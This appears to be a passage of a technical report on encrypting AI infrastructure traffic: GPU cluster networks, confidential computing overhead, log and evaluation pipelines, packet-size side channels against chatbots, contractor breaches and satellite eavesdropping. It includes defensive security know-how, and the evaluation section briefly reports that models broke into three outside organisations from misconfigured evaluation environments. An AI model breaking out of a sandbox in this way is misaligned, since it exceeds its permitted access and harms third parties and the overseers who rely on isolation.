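A tap on the cable bypasses all of these protections. The partition key only determines whether the hardware delivers a packet, so a listener can still read the contents, the partition key and any memory key in the request. InfiniBand adds sequence numbers and two checksums to each message, but the checksums are designed to detect accidental errors. Anyone who alters a packet can recalculate them, whereas recalculating the integrity tags in MACsec and IPsec requires a secret key. An attacker who inserted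 a device into the cable might therefore be able to change gradients as well as read them.

### Where the isolation itself can fail

The subnet manager identifies each network card by a 64-bit identifier. Oracle found that a customer with administrator access to a rented server could change these identifiers, although an NVIDIA developer article describes them as hard-coded and nearly impossible to spoof. NVIDIA's security guide also warns that an untrusted card may report a false identifier. An attacker could claim another machine's identifier and try to enter its partition. Even if the subnet manager detected the duplicate, it would disable both cards, cutting off an innocent customer.

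Oracle's remedy is to record the identifier of every card and switch at the factory, then give the subnet manager a file showing which device should appear on which port. If the wrong device appears on a port, the manager disables only that port.

The management key, which stops anyone but the subnet manager from reconfiguring a device, has weaknesses that depend on its settings. When a device receives a management packet with the wrong key, it reports this to the subnet manager and waits. If the manager doesn't reply within a set period, for example because it is down, the device drops the protection so that a replacement manager can take over. An operator can prevent this by setting the period to zero, which makes the device wait indefinitely. At the lowest protection setting, a device also includes its management key in the reply to a routine request for information.

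Oracle gives every device a different management key and changes the keys daily. The network card's firmware also blocks customers from sending subnet management packets, which protects the network when the subnet manager is absent. Oracle says it needed these measures because InfiniBand's designers did not plan for hostile customers with full control of their servers. Oracle describes how it keeps customers apart but does not describe encrypting their data.

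### RDMA over Ethernet

Many clusters instead run RDMA over Ethernet, using RoCE. Oracle's first large clusters did this, and each server had to pass 802.1X authentication before it could reach the back-end network. This too is admission control, and it does not encrypt the packets of the servers it admits.

Ethernet gives the operator more ways to add encryption. MACsec can protect the traffic hop by hop. The current version of RoCE uses ordinary IP packets, so IPsec can protect them from one server to another if the network cards can encrypt fast enough. Neither method works until someone sets up keys and rules at each end.

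Google's PSP protocol suits encrypting traffic between GPUs because it runs in the network card, but it is unclear whether Google encrypts the direct connections among its own AI chips. The Ultra Ethernet specification, a newer industry design for AI networks, also provides for encryption. Manufacturers may still leave it out and operators may not turn it on, so a buyer should ask whether it is both included and turned on.

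An engineer can also test directly whether a link is encrypted by filling a block of GPU memory with a recognisable pattern, sending it to another server and capturing the packets at a switch. If the pattern appears in the capture, the link is unencrypted. The engineer would have to repeat the test for each kind of traffic, because the network card may treat RDMA differently from ordinary connections.

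### Software that assumes a trusted network

The software running over the network could encrypt data before sending it, but the most widely used packages generally don't. Many developers train their models in PyTorch. According to the *Security Policy* included with version 2.6.0, PyTorch's distributed features send messages unencrypted and have no authorisation protocol, "for performance reasons". They also accept connections from anywhere and run whatever work they receive, so anyone who can reach the network can execute code with the same privileges as the person running PyTorch.

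PyTorch normally uses NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, to exchange data between GPUs. The warning covers the PyTorch component that calls NCCL, so engineers should treat gradients and sharded weights sent this way as plaintext unless the hardware encrypts them.

vLLM, a popular program for serving models, inherits the problem. vLLM's *Security* page describes all communication between machines as "insecure by default", including KV caches and the traffic of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism. Its developers tell users to put the machines on an isolated network and to block every incoming connection except those to the API. Setting an API key doesn't fully protect even that. The key covers addresses that begin with /v1, but another address on the same server, /invocations, runs the model without asking for it.

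Ray, which distributes work across a cluster, lets users turn on TLS for gRPC, the system that carries most of its internal messages. *TLS Authentication*, an older Ray guide, warns that TLS slows Ray down, by a large amount for small workloads and relatively less for large ones. This TLS would not cover gradients that a PyTorch program running under Ray sends through NCCL. Ray's *Security* page says that TLS does not replace an isolated network. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) acknowledges that, until November 2025, open-source Ray did not require authentication to use its dashboard or API. Version 2.52.0 added access tokens, which users have to enable.

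It can be hard to keep such software on a private network. OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in the vLLM service that transferred KV caches. Even when an administrator gave the service a private address, PyTorch listened on all the machine's network connections. An attacker who could reach any of those connections could send malicious data and take control of the server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) describes a similar mistake, in which vLLM opened an internal channel on every connection. Its severity rating lists a high risk of disruption but no loss of confidentiality, so it was probably of little use for stealing data. Both cases support Rescorla and Korver's warning about walled gardens.

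### Encrypting the traffic with confidential computing

Confidential computing is the main way to encrypt traffic inside an NVIDIA server, and the operator has to turn it on. It combines two systems. Intel's TDX, or an equivalent from another manufacturer, runs the customer's virtual machine in encrypted memory that the host's software cannot read. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends this protection to the GPUs. Before the GPU releases its session keys, the hardware provides signed measurements of the software it has loaded, so the customer can check them remotely.

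On the H100, confidential computing encrypted PCIe traffic for a single GPU. The next generation, Blackwell, can also encrypt NVLink traffic. Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead on one server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. They ran each workload twice with the same disks, model files and GPUs, changing only whether confidential computing was on. They also restarted the system between runs because they had found that leftover GPU activity could make a 2% overhead look like 16%.

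| Workload | Cost of confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Serving on one GPU, patched software | Typically under 1% |
| Serving on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Serving on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Serving on one GPU, unpatched software | 34 to 39% |
| Training a mixture-of-experts model on eight GPUs | 11% |
| Training a dense model on eight GPUs, 16-bit | 13% |
| Training a dense model on eight GPUs, 8-bit | 24% |

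The serving figures show the reduction in output per second, and the training figures show the extra time per step. For the four- and eight-GPU serving results, Asad and Grunseid used MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, and took the median of five runs in each condition. In two separate sessions on eight GPUs, output per second fell by 2.8% and 3.6%.

One cause of the slowdown is the extra time it takes to send instructions to the GPU. The main processor controls a GPU by submitting small programs called kernels, and confidential computing encrypts this control channel. Each submission took 3.45 microseconds without confidential computing and 15.7 with it. In a test program that made 181 submissions per step, the time per step rose from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the researchers recorded the whole step as a CUDA graph, which the GPU can replay after a single submission,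 a step took 2,500 microseconds without confidential computing and 2,589 with it, a difference of about 4%.

The gap in the first version of that test is larger than the roughly 2,200 microseconds that 181 submissions would add at 12 microseconds each. Asad and Grunseid treat 12 microseconds as a minimum, and they measured about 31 microseconds per submission on an eight-GPU setup.

Unpatched serving software has a related delay. It normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but under confidential computing it has to wait for the copy to finish. With 64 simultaneous requests to a small model, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and output fell by 39%. A patch fixes this by moving the copy to a separate worker thread. The two rows in the table are not a strict before and after, because the result of under 1% comes from a model with 72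 billion weights and the unpatched result from one with 8 billion. But in a separate comparison, the patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the speed without confidential computing.

The second cause is encrypted NVLink traffic, and better software cannot remove it. Encryption slowed direct copies between GPUs by 11 to 18% and raised the delay on small writes from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The speed of the operation that combines gradients or activations across GPUs fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, a drop of about 16%, although the paper lists it as 10%.

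The overhead of encryption depends on how often the GPUs have to wait for each other. Reading a prompt requires a large exchange of activations, but generating each further token requires only a small one. With 1,024-token prompts, the overhead on eight GPUs was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. Four GPUs produced 94% as much text as eight, with half the percentage overhead, because fewer GPUs took part in each exchange. Training has a higher overhead than serving because it involves constant large exchanges.

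Encryption also slows weight loading. The measured transfer rate from the server's memory to a GPU was 3.5 GB/s with encryption and 51.6 GB/s without it. If eight GPUs each loaded an eighth of a one-terabyte model at those speeds, loading would take about 36 seconds instead of 2.4. An operator who loads a model once and serves it for a week would hardly notice the delay.

The paired design makes these results more convincing than a comparison between two different servers would be. But Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company that benefits from low overhead figures, and their headline range of 10 to 13% for training leaves out the 24% they measured with 8-bit values. They recommend 16-bit training under confidential computing, and in their tests 16-bit was also slightly faster than 8-bit with confidential computing off. They cite NVIDIA's finding of similarly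 low overhead for inference, but NVIDIA sells the hardware. They assumed the system was secure and did not measure traffic between servers.

### The missing link between servers

Large training runs use thousands of GPUs, so most of these runs depend on the network between servers, which the benchmark left out. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential computing blocks GPUDirect RDMA on this network, so data going from one GPU to another has to pass through both servers' processors.

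This detour uses the encrypted PCIe channel, which reached at most about 10 GB/s per GPU in their tests because a single processor core does the encryption. If the detour is no faster than 10 GB/s, each GPU could use only about a fifth of the 50 GB/s that a 400 Gbit/s network card can carry.

The detour doesn't protect data on the network cable either. PCIe encryption ends inside the confidential virtual machine, so the software there has to encrypt the data again before passing it to the network card, which PyTorch does not do, as described above. A developer could therefore turn on confidential computing in every server and still send sharded weights between servers in plaintext.

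A standard called TDISP is meant to solve the first of these problems. It would bring a GPU and a network card into the protected area together, so they could exchange data directly again. Asad and Grunseid describe it as a future option that their hardware and drivers did not yet support.

### How much computing the encryption needs

The arithmetic of encryption is a small part of these costs. In a report on hardware that could verify how AI chips are used, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, estimated how much of an H100's computing power it would take to encrypt all its NVLink traffic. They assumed AES-256, which puts each piece of data through 14 rounds of about four operations, or roughly 50 operations per byte. The integrity check adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. The rest follows from the speed of the chip and of the link:

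- 900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75 operations per byte = 6.75 × 10¹³ operations per second
- 6.75 × 10¹³ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) ≈ 3.4%

They round this to about 3% and call it an order-of-magnitude estimate. The same method gives about 0.5% for PCIe traffic at 128 GB/s.

This 3% is a share of computing power that Petrie and Aarne estimated for an older chip. It happens to match the loss of output that Asad and Grunseid measured on a newer chip when serving on eight GPUs. Their benchmark showed almost no effect on the GPU's calculations. The loss came from waiting for encrypted instructions and transfers, which a count of operations doesn't include. Better hardware might reduce the waiting. As Petrie and Aarne point out, the usual mode of AES lets a chip prepare the scrambling pattern before the data arrives, leaving only a very quick step afterwards.

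Encrypting traffic between servers also interferes with switches that do arithmetic on the data. NVIDIA's SHARP system has switches add up gradients so that each server sends and receives less data, but the switches must be able to read the gradients to do this. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving such switches their own keys so they can decrypt the data, add it up and encrypt the result, though each switch would then be another endpoint to defend. Blackwell's confidential mode avoids a similar problem on NVLink by blocking multicast, in which a switch copies one GPU's data to several others, so some software has to use a different method.

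### When plaintext is acceptable

The case for leaving this traffic unencrypted is strongest when a developer owns the building, employs the people in it and doesn't share the cluster. An outsider would have to get past the guards, find a useful cable and install equipment that could record 50 GB/s without anyone noticing. An insider with administrator access to a training server doesn't need to tap a cable, because the weights are in that server's memory.

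Encryption also makes performance problems in a cluster harder to diagnose. NVIDIA disables detailed GPU profiling in confidential mode so that the measurements don't leak protected data, and the GPU's usual timers become unreliable. Engineers use both to find out why a training run is slow. They could do some of this work on unprotected machines with non-sensitive data, but they would not see the delays that encryption itself causes.

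The cost of this overhead matters more for training than for serving. On a run that cost as much as GPT-4's reported $78 million, an overhead of 10 to 13% would add about $8 million to $10 million, though a result from eight GPUs may not hold for thousands. For serving, a loss of 1.5 to 3% of output is modest, provided the software is up to date.

In a rented facility, the developer doesn't choose the guards, technicians or switch administrators. Partition keys don't protect against these people, because the operator assigns the keys. Shared clusters add the risk that another customer will find a gap in the isolation. Oracle found and closed one such gap, which involved spoofed identifiers. Confidential computing is a good choice for serving valuable weights under these conditions, especially when the model fits in one server and its activations don't have to cross the back-end network. RAND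 also calls for it at SL4, the second-highest of its security levels.

The choice is harder for training in a rented building, because the cables between servers are the easiest to tap and confidential computing does not protect them, so the developer must. On a RoCE network, IPsec in the network cards could protect them, though it would reduce speed somewhat and take some work. On InfiniBand, the developer would have to either encrypt the data in software before sending it or rent the whole hall and control who enters it.

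## Logs, evaluation data and connections to contractors

Once a model is in service, most of the data leaving the cluster is text: prompts and answers, log records, and evaluation tasks and results. This text is more likely to be encrypted in transit (with TLS) than the data on the cables between GPU servers. But TLS protects only a single connection, and the text passes through many programs. Each program decrypts the text, reads it and opens a new connection, which may have different settings.

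### A prompt and its answer

Suppose a company's program sends a question to a commercial model:

1. The program opens a TLS connection and sends the prompt together with an API key, a long password that identifies the customer.
2. Some companies put a gateway in between, which forwards requests to several model providers. The gateway ends the first TLS connection, reads the prompt and opens a second connection to the provider.
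3. The provider's front-end server ends that connection. The prompt is now readable on the provider's side, and the provider decides whether to encrypt it again on its way to the GPUs.
4. The model processes the prompt as plaintext, usually with unencrypted traffic between its GPUs, as described in the previous section.
5. The answer returns by the same route, and the provider may copy both texts to its logs and safety monitoring.

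According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, TLS 1.2 or higher protects data between the customer and OpenAI, and between OpenAI and its service providers. This statement doesn't mention the connections inside OpenAI's own infrastructure, in steps 3 and 4.

Anthropic says it automatically encrypts data from its consumer products in transit and in storage. Its employees cannot read conversations unless a user agrees to share one with feedback or staff need access to enforce the usage policy. Anthropic must therefore be able to decrypt what it stores.

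Some business customers ask for zero data retention, which means the provider discards each request immediately after processing it. This leaves less time for anyone to steal the plaintext from the provider. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes a preview of an OpenAI system that would support zero retention while monitoring for risky activity. Some part of such a system still has to process the conversation unencrypted.

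### A log record

A log record often makes more stops than a prompt. The server writes the record to its own disk, and a small program on the same machine sends it to a collector, which gathers records from many servers. The collector may pass it to Kafka, a queue from which other programs read. One of those programs writes the record to long-term storage, where engineers search it. The record is readable at every stop, so each connection between stops needs its own encryption.

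The table shows the default behavior of common components. These defaults are long-standing, but a managed service or packaged version may change them, so engineers should check the system they run.

| Component | Default | Setting that enforces encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial model API | TLS | None needed, but the client must keep certificate checks on |
| Self-hosted vLLM server | Plain HTTP | A certificate and key for the server, or a TLS proxy in front of it |
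| Amazon S3 object storage | Accepts HTTPS and plain HTTP | A bucket policy that denies requests when `aws:SecureTransport` is false |
| Azure Storage | New accounts refuse plain HTTP | "Secure transfer required", left on |
| Kafka | Plaintext, both to clients and between Kafka servers | Only `SSL` or `SASL_SSL` listeners, with `security.inter.broker.protocol` set to match |
| Syslog | Usually plaintext on port 514 | TLS, normally on port 6514, with port 514 closed |
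| OpenTelemetry Collector | Sends with TLS, but receives plaintext until it has a certificate | A certificate and key under the receiver's `tls` setting |
| NFS network file system | Plaintext | `sec=krb5p`, or `xprtsec=tls` on recent Linux systems |

Secure defaults can fail in practice. In the OpenTelemetry Collector, a popular open-source program for gathering logs and performance data, the sender uses TLS by default, but a newly installed receiver can't, so the connection between them fails. The proper fix is to give the receiver a certificate, but setting `insecure: true` on the sender is quicker. The connection then works, but the records cross the network in plaintext.

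Applications send data to the collector at `http://localhost` by default, which is harmless because the data stays on one machine. An engineer who later moves the collector to another building may change `localhost` to the new address but keep `http`, so the data would travel unencrypted.

Syslog, the traditional logging system on Unix machines, often sends records over UDP, which neither encrypts a message nor confirms its arrival. An attacker on the path can read the records, forge new ones or delete evidence of a break-in. Kafka, by default, sends records unencrypted both between clients and servers and between the servers themselves, which copy records to each other for safekeeping. Encrypting only the client connections leaves the traffic between servers exposed.

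Clusters use network file systems such as NFS for datasets and checkpoints as well as logs. The default NFS security setting, `sec=sys`, doesn't encrypt anything and accepts whatever user number the client sends. The `krb5p` setting verifies users and encrypts their data, while the less strict `krb5` and `krb5i` settings leave the data readable. An engineer who sees "Kerberos" in a configuration could easily assume that all three encrypt.

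An S3 policy that requires HTTPS can reject a plain HTTP request only after S3 receives it, by which time the client may have sent some or all of the file unencrypted. If the request used a signed link (a web address that grants temporary access to a file), an eavesdropper could copy the link and use it over HTTPS until it expires. Blocking outgoing plain HTTP at the sender's firewall prevents both problems.

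Removing passwords and customers' text from a log record before it leaves the first server protects them everywhere the record is later sent, but makes some faults harder to investigate.

### An evaluation task and its results

An outside evaluator usually keeps its test tasks on its own machines and sends them to the model through an API. TLS encrypts the tasks between the evaluator's test program and the developer's front-end server, so a wiretapper can't read them. Encryption in transit can't hide the tasks from the developer, which is the intended recipient and has the most to gain from training on them.

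The evaluator and the developer can arrange the test in other ways, which change who has to trust whom:

| Arrangement | Where TLS ends | Who can read the tasks | Who can copy the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator uses the developer's API | Developer's front-end server | Both | Developer |
| Developer runs the tasks itself | Developer's storage | Both | Developer |
| Evaluator runs a copy of the model | Evaluator's storage | Evaluator | Both |

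An evaluator that receives the weights can keep its tasks secret, but the developer has to trust another organisation's building, staff and network with its most valuable files. Confidential computing is a possible compromise. Each side would encrypt its own files and release the keys only to a protected machine whose software both had checked. Neither could read the other's files, as long as the hardware protection held and the software returned only results.

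When an evaluation tests an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, the model's answers include commands. The evaluator's program runs each command in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and sends the output back to the model through the API. The sandbox may also make its own connections, for example to download software. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations from misconfigured evaluation environments. The misconfigurations were failures of network isolation.

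People often send evaluation results less carefully than the tasks. Evaluators need to send the developer transcripts and a report, and reports tend to go by email or into a shared folder. Even if TLS protects each connection, a transcript that shows how to get past a model's safeguards should have the object security described earlier, with a key that only named people at the developer hold.

### How packet sizes reveal words

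A passive listener who can't decrypt an answer can still measure it. Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it so that the user doesn't have to wait for the whole text. With the ciphers that TLS normally uses, the encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant:

size of encrypted message = size of plaintext + *C*

If each message carries one token and the rest of the message has a fixed length, the listener can subtract that length from the message's size to get the number of characters in the token. Some services resend the whole answer so far with every new token, so the listener instead subtracts the size of the previous message from the size of the current one.

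Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, reconstructed text from these token lengths. Many sentences fit the same lengths. In their example, "She has a ____ and a ____", the missing nouns have four and five letters, which allows at least 880 × 905 = 796,400 combinations (the paper gives 795,600). The researchers therefore trained one language model to guess the first sentence of an answer from its token lengths, and another to guess each later sentence from its token lengths and the previous sentence. They also trained the models on sample answers from the target chatbot, because chatbots repeat certain phrases and have a recognisable style.

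The method accurately reconstructed 29% of answers and identified the topic of 55%. Weiss and colleagues found the leak in services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and several smaller companies, but not in Google's Bard. Cloudflare, which also runs models for customers, responded by adding a random amount of text to each message. Some other services send several tokens together, which hides the length of each one.

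Grouping tokens into one packet still reveals some information about them. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the API of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. One packet was 804 bytes long, about three times the length of a single-token packet, so it probably held three tokens. A listener can subtract 264 bytes of fixed data for each token and learn that the three had 12 characters in total.

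Packet timing also leaks information. Some providers speed up answers with speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Predictable text passes the check more often, so it arrives in larger groups. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) showed that the resulting packet sizes and timings can reveal sensitive information about encrypted prompts and answers.

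### Whisper Leak's test of 28 models

An attacker can learn which customers are asking about a particular subject without reconstructing their text. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested this easier attack on 28 commercially available models in *Whisper Leak*. Both work at Microsoft, which sells access to some of those models.

The researchers used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and asked each version 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, each asked once. They added extra spaces to the questions to prevent providers from answering from a cache, which would have changed the timing. For every answer, they recorded the sizes of the encrypted messages and the time between them. They trained three types of classifier on this data to recognise the money-laundering questions, and tested them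 on 20 versions not used in training.

The study's main score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the attacker flags. A score of 100% means the classifier ranked every conversation on the topic above every unrelated one. The best attack scored 98.6% on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, 91.2% on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, 83.5% on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 71.2% on Amazon's Nova Lite. McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but in their detailed results, 13 scored 98% or higher and 17 scored above 97%.

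These scores come from tests in which money-laundering questions were common. In real traffic they would be rare, so even a low rate of false alarms could swamp the correct ones. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the precision for one target conversation among 10,000 unrelated ones. If *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier flags by mistake, then:

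precision = *r* ÷ (*r* + 10,000 × *f*)

For 17 models, the attacker's projected precision was 100% when catching 20% of target conversations. For eight of those models, it was still 100% when catching half of them.

The projections are less reliable than they look, because a single false alarm can change them greatly. For four models, precision fell from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. The formula gives 10.5% if the classifier wrongly flagged one of 2,343 unrelated conversations, which is a fifth of the 11,716 and so probably the size of the test set. "100% precision" would then mean no false alarms in that set. By a standard statistical rule, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3 ÷ 2,343, or about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker with 20% recall would get about 64 false alarms for every correct one, a precision of 1.5%.

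Microsoft's announcement of the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), also warns that the precision figures are projections limited by the amount and variety of test data. But an attacker may have advantages that the study left out. McDonald and Bar Or collected 121,111 conversations with one model and found that the attack kept improving as they added training data. An attacker could also watch the same person for months, and several suspicious conversations would be stronger evidence than one. The study tested only one topic, phrased in 100 similar ways, so it doesn't show how well the attack would detect a broader subject such as political dissent.

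### Padding, grouping and dummy messages

McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures. The table shows their results for GPT-4o mini, which they chose partly because the countermeasures worked less well on it than on other models.

| Countermeasure | Attack score before | Attack score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding of each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Grouping five tokens per message | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger, less frequent pieces |
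| Inserting dummy messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

The researchers measured padding on Microsoft's live service and simulated the other two methods on recorded traffic. Grouping tokens worked much better on most of the other models they tested, but it isn't reliable everywhere, since Claude 3 Haiku already sent about six tokens at a time and still had a score of 91.2%.

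False alarms rise quickly as the score falls, so even a drop of less than five points could support Microsoft's conclusion that padding on Azure reduced the attack to a level that is "no longer a practical risk". In the main experiment, the same model on Azure scored 93.4%, close to its score with padding, and its projected precision at 10% recall was 2.3%. At that precision, an attacker would get more than 40 false alarms for each correct one. That would make it hard to monitor a whole country, though perhaps not a single person already under suspicion.

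The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some providers declined to make changes, and others never replied. All the attack results except the padding test predate these fixes.

OpenAI now adds random characters to streamed API answers by default, in a field called `obfuscation`. Customers can turn it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that, to their knowledge, only Cloudflare explicitly claimed to pad API traffic. This conflicts with OpenAI's default, but they may have collected their data before OpenAI made the change.

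Zhang and colleagues also identified a problem that a model provider can't fix alone. Many companies build their own chatbots on a provider's API. Even if the provider pads or groups the tokens, the company's server decrypts and unpacks them, then streams them to the user one at a time, so someone monitoring traffic near the user sees the original pattern again.

To measure this, they sent medical and legal questions to several services and trained a classifier to pick the right topic from ten. On medical questions, it was right 73% of the time when they observed GPT-4o's API directly, and 92% when they observed a GPT-based chatbot that forwarded the tokens one at a time. When they simulated a chatbot whose provider padded its messages, the classifier was still right 92% of the time.

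The researchers then tried to reconstruct both sides of the conversation and reported recovering about 70% of the information on average. In their attack, a language model drafts text that fits the observed lengths, and the attacker sends this guess to the same application to see whether its traffic looks similar. Recovery was easier because the questions came from two structured datasets and the attacker started with a collection of similar questions. The medical questions, for example, involved choosing the disease from a given list that best matched some symptoms. Free conversation would probably be harder to recover.

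### Identifying models and agents' tasks

The same kind of analysis can identify which model produced an answer or what job a group of agents is doing. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent 60 prompts to 10 openly available models, 100 times each, and summarised each encrypted conversation with 168 measurements of packet sizes, timing and order.

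In a detailed test, a classifier identified the right model 96% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The most useful measurements were of bursts, which are runs of packets in the same direction. The classifier was 94% accurate using bursts alone, which suggests that hiding only the sizes or only the timing of packets would leave much of the identifying information. It also distinguished a 14-billion-parameter model from a version of the same model with further training in science.

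When the researchers held the model constant and looked only at its answers, they correctly identified which of six types of prompt had produced an answer in 67% of cases, compared with 17% for random guessing. The types included code generation, summarisation and mathematical reasoning. The classifier most often confused code with mathematics, and the model tends to write similar step-by-step answers for both.

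Their results on agents are more relevant to evaluations. Teams of two to five agents worked on ten types of task, including bug fixing, clinical reasoning and contract analysis. An observer who saw all the traffic between the agents and their model identified the type of task with about 85% accuracy. With traffic from only one agent, accuracy was 67 to 78%, depending on how the team was organised. When the classifier was trained on teams organised differently, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, still well above the 10% expected from guessing.

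An observer on an evaluator's internet connection might therefore learn which kind of ability a developer is testing a model for. This attack would be harder in practice than in these experiments. The researchers ran small models on their own server, recorded traffic at the client or inside the server, and gave the classifier a fixed list of possible answers. The internet would add delays, and a commercial provider might pad its messages. An observer would also have no labelled traffic from an unreleased model to train a classifier on.

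Evaluators can hide the length of each token from a listener simply by turning streaming off. Chatbot users would dislike waiting for the complete answer, but a test program can do so. The listener can still learn the answer's total length and how long it took. An agent's sequence of requests can also reveal information, but an evaluator can obscure it by running different tests at the same time over one encrypted tunnel. Log collectors can similarly send records in large batches at fixed intervals, so that a listener can't infer from a sudden rise in traffic that an attack or an outage has begun.

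### How contractors connect

AI developers hire outside companies to write and label training data, test models, analyse how customers use their products and maintain equipment. These companies usually connect in one of four ways, each with a different weak point:

- **API keys.** TLS hides the key on the network, but anyone who finds it in a file or a log can use it from anywhere. The developer can limit a key to certain network addresses, or use mutual TLS, which requires the contractor's machine to present a certificate of its own.
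- **VPNs.** A virtual private network encrypts traffic from the contractor's computer only as far as a gateway at the edge of the developer's network. Malware on the contractor's computer can use the tunnel too.
- **Shared storage.** The developer and contractor exchange files through a cloud folder or signed links. A signed link works for whoever holds it, so it needs to expire quickly.
- **Machines that the developer controls.** The contractor works in the developer's building or uses a remote desktop, which sends pictures of the screen instead of the files. This makes bulk copying much harder, though the contractor can still photograph the screen.

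The last option suits evaluation tasks and unreleased models, because the files stay on computers that the developer manages. It is slow and expensive for a labelling company with thousands of workers, who typically use their own computers.

Developers publish little detail about the security terms they set for vendors. OpenAI promises TLS 1.2 or higher between itself and its service providers, which is unusually specific but covers only the connection. After a breach at one of its vendors in November 2025, OpenAI said it was expanding security reviews and "elevating security requirements for all partners and vendors". It didn't list the requirements, so customers can't tell whether a vendor must use mutual TLS, delete data by a certain date or encrypt traffic inside its own network.

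### Breaches at Mixpanel and Mercor

Breach reports are a poor guide to how often AI companies' network links are tapped, because a passive wiretap may leave no trace for the victim to find, whereas an intruder who logs in and exports a database leaves records and may demand money. The reports are more useful for checking whether encryption in transit would have stopped the attacks that were discovered.

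Mixpanel provided web analytics for the site where OpenAI's API customers manage their accounts. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel discovered on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. The data could include customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and account numbers. OpenAI said that no prompts, answers, passwords or API keys were exposed. It first said the breach affected API users, then clarified in December that it also affected some ChatGPT users who had logged in to the API site or contacted the help centre.

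Apostol reports in *Mixpanel Breach Exposes Limited OpenAI API User Analytics Data* that the attack on Mixpanel began with deceptive text messages. Encrypting the link from the customer's browser to Mixpanel would not have prevented the theft, because the attacker took the data from Mixpanel's systems after it arrived. OpenAI could have reduced the damage by sending Mixpanel less data, such as a random number for each customer instead of a name and email address. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers that attackers could use the stolen details to write convincing phishing messages. A customer who fell for one might give away an API key that the breach had not exposed.

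Mercor recruits experts to produce training data, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data. The attackers had tampered with LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program use many models through one interface. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that the breach exposed methods for training leading models and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) noted that Mercor's contractors work on evaluation as well as training, so a breach there could in principle reach both kinds of data.

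Poisoning a library is an attack on the endpoint. LiteLLM handles prompts and API keys before TLS encrypts them and answers after TLS decrypts them, so malicious code inside it could read all of these without intercepting network traffic. The code could also send the data out over its own TLS connection, which would be hard for a network monitor to distinguish from ordinary model traffic. Mercor would have had a better chance of stopping the attack if it had installed only library versions it had checked, and had blocked its servers from connecting to unfamiliar addresses. Its customers could have limited their losses by giving Mercor only the material it needed for current work and requiring it to delete that material once the work was done.

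## What researchers found on satellite backhaul

Outsiders can rarely check whether a company encrypts its private links, because they would have to tap a cable. But a satellite broadcasts to everyone below it, so anyone with a dish can see which organisations leave their internal traffic unencrypted. *Don't Look Up* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest public survey of this kind. About half of the links it covered carried readable internet packets. Many of these links were backhaul, which connects a remote site, such as a cell tower, to the operator's main network.

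### How one signal reaches a continent

A geostationary (GEO) satellite circles above the equator at the same rate as the Earth rotates, so it appears to stay still and a dish on the ground can remain pointed at it. Most GEO satellites simply receive a signal, amplify it and send it back down over a wide area. Each satellite has dozens of repeaters, called transponders, with their own frequencies and coverage areas.

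A company that wants a satellite link leases time on a transponder and installs equipment at both ends. A hub connected to the internet or the company's private network communicates with terminals at the remote sites. The satellite only repeats what it receives, so the equipment on the ground has to do any encryption.

The signal from the hub to the terminals often covers an area about 10,000 kilometres across, because one beam has to serve many sites. A text message sent to one cell tower can therefore reach dishes thousands of kilometres away. The signal in the other direction covers a smaller area around the hub. The largest coverage area is a third of the Earth's surface according to the paper, and 40% according to UC San Diego's web page for the project, *Eavesdropping on Internal Networks via Unencrypted Satellites*.

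### Scanning from one roof

The researchers put a 110-centimetre television dish on a university roof in La Jolla, California. They added a motor to turn it and a tuner card to record the signal on a computer. The parts they list cost $650 in total, although the paper rounds this to $600 and UC San Diego's *The Sky is Full of Secrets* gives $800.

The dish was hard to aim. Its motor turned on only one axis, so a small error in its starting direction could put satellites at the edges of its range out of reach. Compasses weren't accurate enough to correct this, so the researchers looked for transponders that broadcast their satellite's name or position and used them as reference points. This correction added 14 satellites and 110 transponders to the scan.

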